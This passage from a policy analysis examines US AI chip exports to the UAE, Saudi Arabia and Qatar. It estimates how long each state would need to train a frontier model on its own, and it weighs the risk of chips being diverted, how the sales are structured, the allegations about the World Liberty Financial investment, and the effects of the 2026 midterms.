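| Mine, UAE | A state after a cutoff | 5,600 to 35,000, not replaced | Best models of 2025 | 9–39 months |
| Mine, Saudi Arabia | A state after a cutoff | 6,000 to 35,000, not replaced | Best models of 2025 | 15–48 months |

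Finke's treaty and Gan's pause would both stop the frontier from advancing, so the Gulf's chips would count for more. Researchers would probably keep improving their methods, so matching a run at the limit would take less compute each year. If the leaders stopped at today's level, the 35,000 GB300s could match them within about a year by the end of 2028, even at the high end of my estimate for a current frontier run.

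## Do chip sales to the Gulf make independent frontier training more likely?

Chip sales make independent training easier for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but they also give both states more to lose by trying it. The sales save months rather than years, because after a service cutoff a state would usually need longer to rebuild its team than to train the model. Chips help with recruitment only by making the jobs more attractive. Who runs the chips therefore matters a great deal, because engineers who have run a large cluster themselves can carry on after a cutoff.

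### What supporters expect

The Trump administration wants American companies to supply the world's AI hardware before Chinese companies can. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, argued that protecting the American lead was not enough and that "we also have a duty to promote American technological leadership". The U.S. Department of Commerce presented its Qatar deal as a gain for exports and for America's position in AI. For the UAE, BIS also gave military reasons, which according to the law firm Baker McKenzie included the UAE's defence partnership and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

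The Middle East Institute expects approved sales to keep Gulf data centres on American technology as they grow, and to let American companies serve customers in Asia and Africa from there. It also thinks clear public standards would encourage other countries to choose American technology over Chinese.

The UAE's record mostly supports this view. G42 removed its Huawei equipment before it received any chips under the new partnership, so the prospect of a sale was enough to change its conduct. In November 2026 the UAE, Qatar and Israel were deepening their technology cooperation with the United States, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026).

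The Saudi record is more mixed. Huawei still runs a cloud service in the kingdom, and Humain's strongest announced model came from China's MiniMax. American chip sales have helped keep Chinese chips out of Saudi Arabia's largest projects, but they haven't kept out Chinese models, which run well on Nvidia hardware.

Supporters also warn that refusing to sell chips would send Gulf buyers to China. This argument is less convincing for training than for inference, because Huawei's chips are slow and scarce. Congress may make them scarcer through the Match Act, which would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The act is one of three chip bills now attached to the annual defence bill.

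### What critics fear

Critics in Congress worry most about diversion, in which chips sold to one country end up serving another. Republican Senator Tom Cotton says he warned the administration about smuggling and remote access from the start, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip tagged. Both were responding to the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China.

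There is less public evidence of diversion in the Gulf. In November BIS required new licences for AI chip sales to five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips*, 2026). Saudi Arabia's absence from the list is only weak evidence that BIS considers it lower risk, because chips sent there already needed a licence. The UAE's absence is stronger evidence, although BIS had relaxed its rules for the country only four months earlier and would have had to reverse that decision to include it.

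The November rule on remote access has already had some effect. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent B300s. It also reports that the Commerce Department approved nearly 879,000 chips for China itself between December 2025 and May 2026. They include Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100, so the approvals come to roughly five times the computing speed of G42's and Humain's original allowances combined. It is unclear how many of the chips China received. Diversion from the Gulf looks small by comparison, and it would leave the Gulf states with fewer chips for their own training run.

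The concern that computing power is leaving America is more relevant to independent training. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) supports the Gulf partnerships, with conditions. She would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while partners would get "subfrontier" amounts of computing power. She also wants safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power.

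Neither state is close to that. Publicly known licences allow the two countries roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 12 per cent of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. But approvals are growing quickly. Qatar's 300,000 chips, if they are as fast as GB300s, would bring the total for the three states to about 950,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what OpenAI was using then. The Middle East has about 1 GW of data centres of all kinds, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW planned, according to EnterpriseAM.

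Critics also fear that the buyers will gain leverage over Washington. Each round of approvals has been more generous than the last. G42's limit of 35,000 chips lasted less than eight months, and Qatar then received an allowance several times larger. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo and is a director at the consultancy McLarty Associates, sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies. He offers this as reassurance that cooperation will last, but it also makes the threat of a cutoff less credible than it was, because a future administration that carried it out would hurt American companies.

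### What the two governments want

When the first chips arrived in May, the UAE's ambassador said "We are not hedging". He has an incentive to say that in Washington, but Emirati state funds still invest in China, and MBZUAI is training its own models. Soliman describes Gulf sovereignty as "a spectrum of growing autonomy" that no single foreign power can fully control. He thinks cheap energy, open-source models and long-term investment will produce it gradually. That seems a better description than either full commitment to America or a secret plan to leave.

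**Income** favours staying with American partners. No public figures show what either state earns from renting out AI chips, so these estimates are rough. Assuming a GB300 rents for $3 an hour, 35,000 fully rented chips bring in about $920 million a year. Using them all for a 100-day training run would give up $250 million of that. Including experiments at MiniMax's ratio, the total lost rent would be about $1.1 billion. Both governments could afford this. The larger cost would come from customers, since OpenAI and its competitors would have less reason to rent from a state that was trying to compete with them.

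**Control under domestic law** is the strongest motive for a national programme. Governments want health records, financial systems and defence applications to run under their own laws rather than a foreign cloud company's. But Eric Leandri, chief executive of the Emirati company Aleria, told The National that sovereign AI is unnecessary for most of its work and critical for about 30 per cent. An open-weight model on locally run chips can already do much of that critical work. Training its own frontier model would protect a government if a foreign developer stopped releasing models, but it would be very expensive.

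Some officials are also discussing "digital embassies", in which a state keeps servers abroad under its own laws. Estonia has stored copies of government databases in Luxembourg this way since 2019. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet, and one would protect data but not make a state more able to train models.

A break with Washington would damage **security** more than any other aim. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both rely on American weapons, and the war with Iran has made the UAE more dependent on American interceptors. A frontier model would not replace these weapons. Starting a training programme while the partnership lasted would be less dangerous, because no published rule forbids it. But it would conflict with what people like Egan want, which is to keep frontier training among America's closest allies, and Washington could respond by slowing chip licences.

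Saudi Arabia and the UAE gain more from being able to turn to China than they would from doing so, because buying Huawei chips in bulk would put either state's supply of American chips at risk. Saudi Arabia has used the option more openly, by hiring MiniMax, and it has less to lose than the UAE because its chip licences are already less secure.

An independent frontier programme would therefore harm three of these aims and serve the fourth, control under domestic law, at a high price. The ability to start one is more useful. As with Japan in Fuhrmann's account of nuclear latency, a government can gain influence from what others think it could do, without doing it. Both states have good reason to build up trained staff and locally run clusters while remaining loyal customers. American officials who want to prevent a breakout should expect gradual preparation rather than a sudden decision.

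### How a sale could lengthen breakout time

The seller can slow a state's move to independent frontier training by limiting how many chips the state controls or how quickly they arrive, but both methods have drawbacks.

| Design | Example | Cost to the seller | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies operate the chips | Up to 200,000 of Qatar's 300,000 | Americans must staff and protect sites within reach of Iranian drones | Less control, and less practice for local engineers |
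| National companies buy up to a limit | 35,000 each for G42 and Humain in 2025 | Fewer sales | Too few chips to fill planned data centres |
| Staged deliveries | No published schedule yet | Later revenue and more inspections | Buildings stand idle and chips arrive late in their useful life |
| Expiring approvals | G42 and Core42, until April 2027 | Repeated negotiations | Harder to plan and to borrow |

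**American operation** is the most effective of these, mainly because local engineers get no practice in running the cluster. Ownership also matters, because Qatar could keep the chips after the operators left if a Qatari company owned them, but otherwise could get them only through a hostile break. The Commerce Department says the 200,000 chips will go to data centres "operated by" American companies, while The Wall Street Journal describes the data centres as "owned by" them.

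The division of chips in the Qatar deal would add only about six weeks to a repeat of Grok 4's training run. If QAI's 100,000 chips matched GB300s, they could complete the run in about 66 days at 35 per cent utilisation, while all 300,000 could do it in 22 days. The whole project would take a year or more for other reasons. The division would limit Qatar more at the frontier, where training runs are much larger.

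The share of chips set aside for national companies has also grown. An earlier proposal for the UAE would have allowed up to 500,000 chips a year, with about 100,000 for G42, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). That is about a fifth, compared with a third in Qatar.

National limits would constrain the Gulf states less if they pooled their chips. Yasir Atalan of CSIS told EnterpriseAM that they will need to treat their separate investments as a shared regional project. The allowances of G42, Humain and QAI total 170,000 chips, which could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, just inside the range for a frontier run today. But the chips would be in three countries, some would not arrive until 2028, and the three governments would have to trust one another with the resulting model.

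Staged deliveries keep the installed stock of chips small, much as the 2015 nuclear deal did with Iran's stock of enriched uranium. If QAI's chips arrived in four equal batches and supply ended after the first, QAI would have 25,000 chips and would need nearly nine months to repeat Grok 4's run, instead of 66 days with all 100,000. The delay would be shorter if QAI only wanted to match the best models of 2025 using today's methods, which would take about 60 days on 25,000 chips and 15 on 100,000.

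The Middle East Institute instead asks for a fixed timetable between approval and delivery. It points out that a better generation of chips soon arrives, so a delay reduces what the buyer earns. As a compromise, Washington could publish the delivery date of each batch in advance and hold one back only if the buyer failed an inspection. The buyer could then plan its buildings, and Washington would keep some leverage until the last batch.

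Expiring approvals don't affect chips already installed. They can shorten breakout time if they don't limit quantity, because the buyer has a reason to stockpile before the deadline. G42 has that incentive until April. BIS could remove it by combining the expiry date with a yearly limit. Other Emirati companies still need a licence, including Aleria, which agreed to buy Blackwell-generation systems in March.

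Foster's planned bill would require chips to stop working unless their licences were renewed. That would lengthen breakout time more than any of these designs, but it would also give every foreign buyer a reason to look for chips that Washington could not disable. Egan suggests that the United States instead reduce demand by offering partners good AI applications, so that fewer of them feel they need frontier computing power of their own. This would cost American companies little, but it would not satisfy a government that mainly fears being cut off.

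### The World Liberty Financial investment

Some lawmakers doubt that strategy alone explains the sales. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, the Abu Dhabi investment vehicle Aryam Investment 1 agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. IBTimes UK reports that Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, backed the purchase. Four months later Trump attended the unveiling of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

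Senate Democrats alleged in June 2026 that the UAE had received a series of favourable decisions after investing in World Liberty, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026). James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, renewed the criticism on 25 November and said that subpoenas and sworn testimony could reveal more about the agreement. In October a shareholder of the cryptocurrency company Circle had sued Trump and World Liberty, alleging that the investment broke the constitutional ban on officials accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Circle says it had no part in bringing the case.

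World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy and a co-founder, was involved in the transaction. The White House also denies any conflict of interest. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 shows that his companies received more than $250 million from selling interests in the business, money he shared with family members.

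The timing is consistent with the World Liberty investment having influenced chip approvals, but doesn't prove it. The administration gave Humain the same allowance as G42 on the same day, without a Saudi stake in World Liberty. However, the Saudi state fund that owns Humain had earlier put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, so Humain is an imperfect comparison. BIS's published reasons for the UAE's better status in July 2026 concern defence, export enforcement and commercial ties. If investigators found that the World Liberty investment had bought approvals, G42's access to new chips would be the part of the policy most at risk, but the chips it already had would remain in Abu Dhabi.

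### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When they take over on 3 January 2027, they will be able to demand documents and testimony. They plan to investigate the World Liberty stake, the money for Kushner's firm and a $400 million aircraft that Qatar gave the United States, according to Yeni Asya's *Trump ailesine soruşturma*, which relays a Washington Post report. The Saudi, Emirati and Qatari governments have received warnings about the inquiries.

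The election has not stopped the sales. The Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal 20 days after the vote, and a week later Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. The Commerce Department can legally approve or block exports without asking Congress, and Democrats can't override a presidential veto on their own (Gioino 2026, *‘Lawyer up’*). An override needs two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican members of the House.

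Congress might have the votes to override a veto of chip restrictions. The Megaspeed scandal has made Republicans more willing to restrict Nvidia, and Talking Points Memo reports talk of a veto-proof majority. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills in the defence package, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. These bills target China, however, and none would stop an Emirati or Saudi company from training a large model on chips it had bought legally.

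The new majority could have more effect by publishing export licence records, which are normally confidential. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to reveal that 879,000 chips had been approved for China. His Democratic successor could do the same for the Gulf, showing how many chips Washington had licensed to each operator and perhaps on what conditions. BIS must decide by 6 April, about three months after the new Congress convenes, whether to extend its approval of G42 and Core42.
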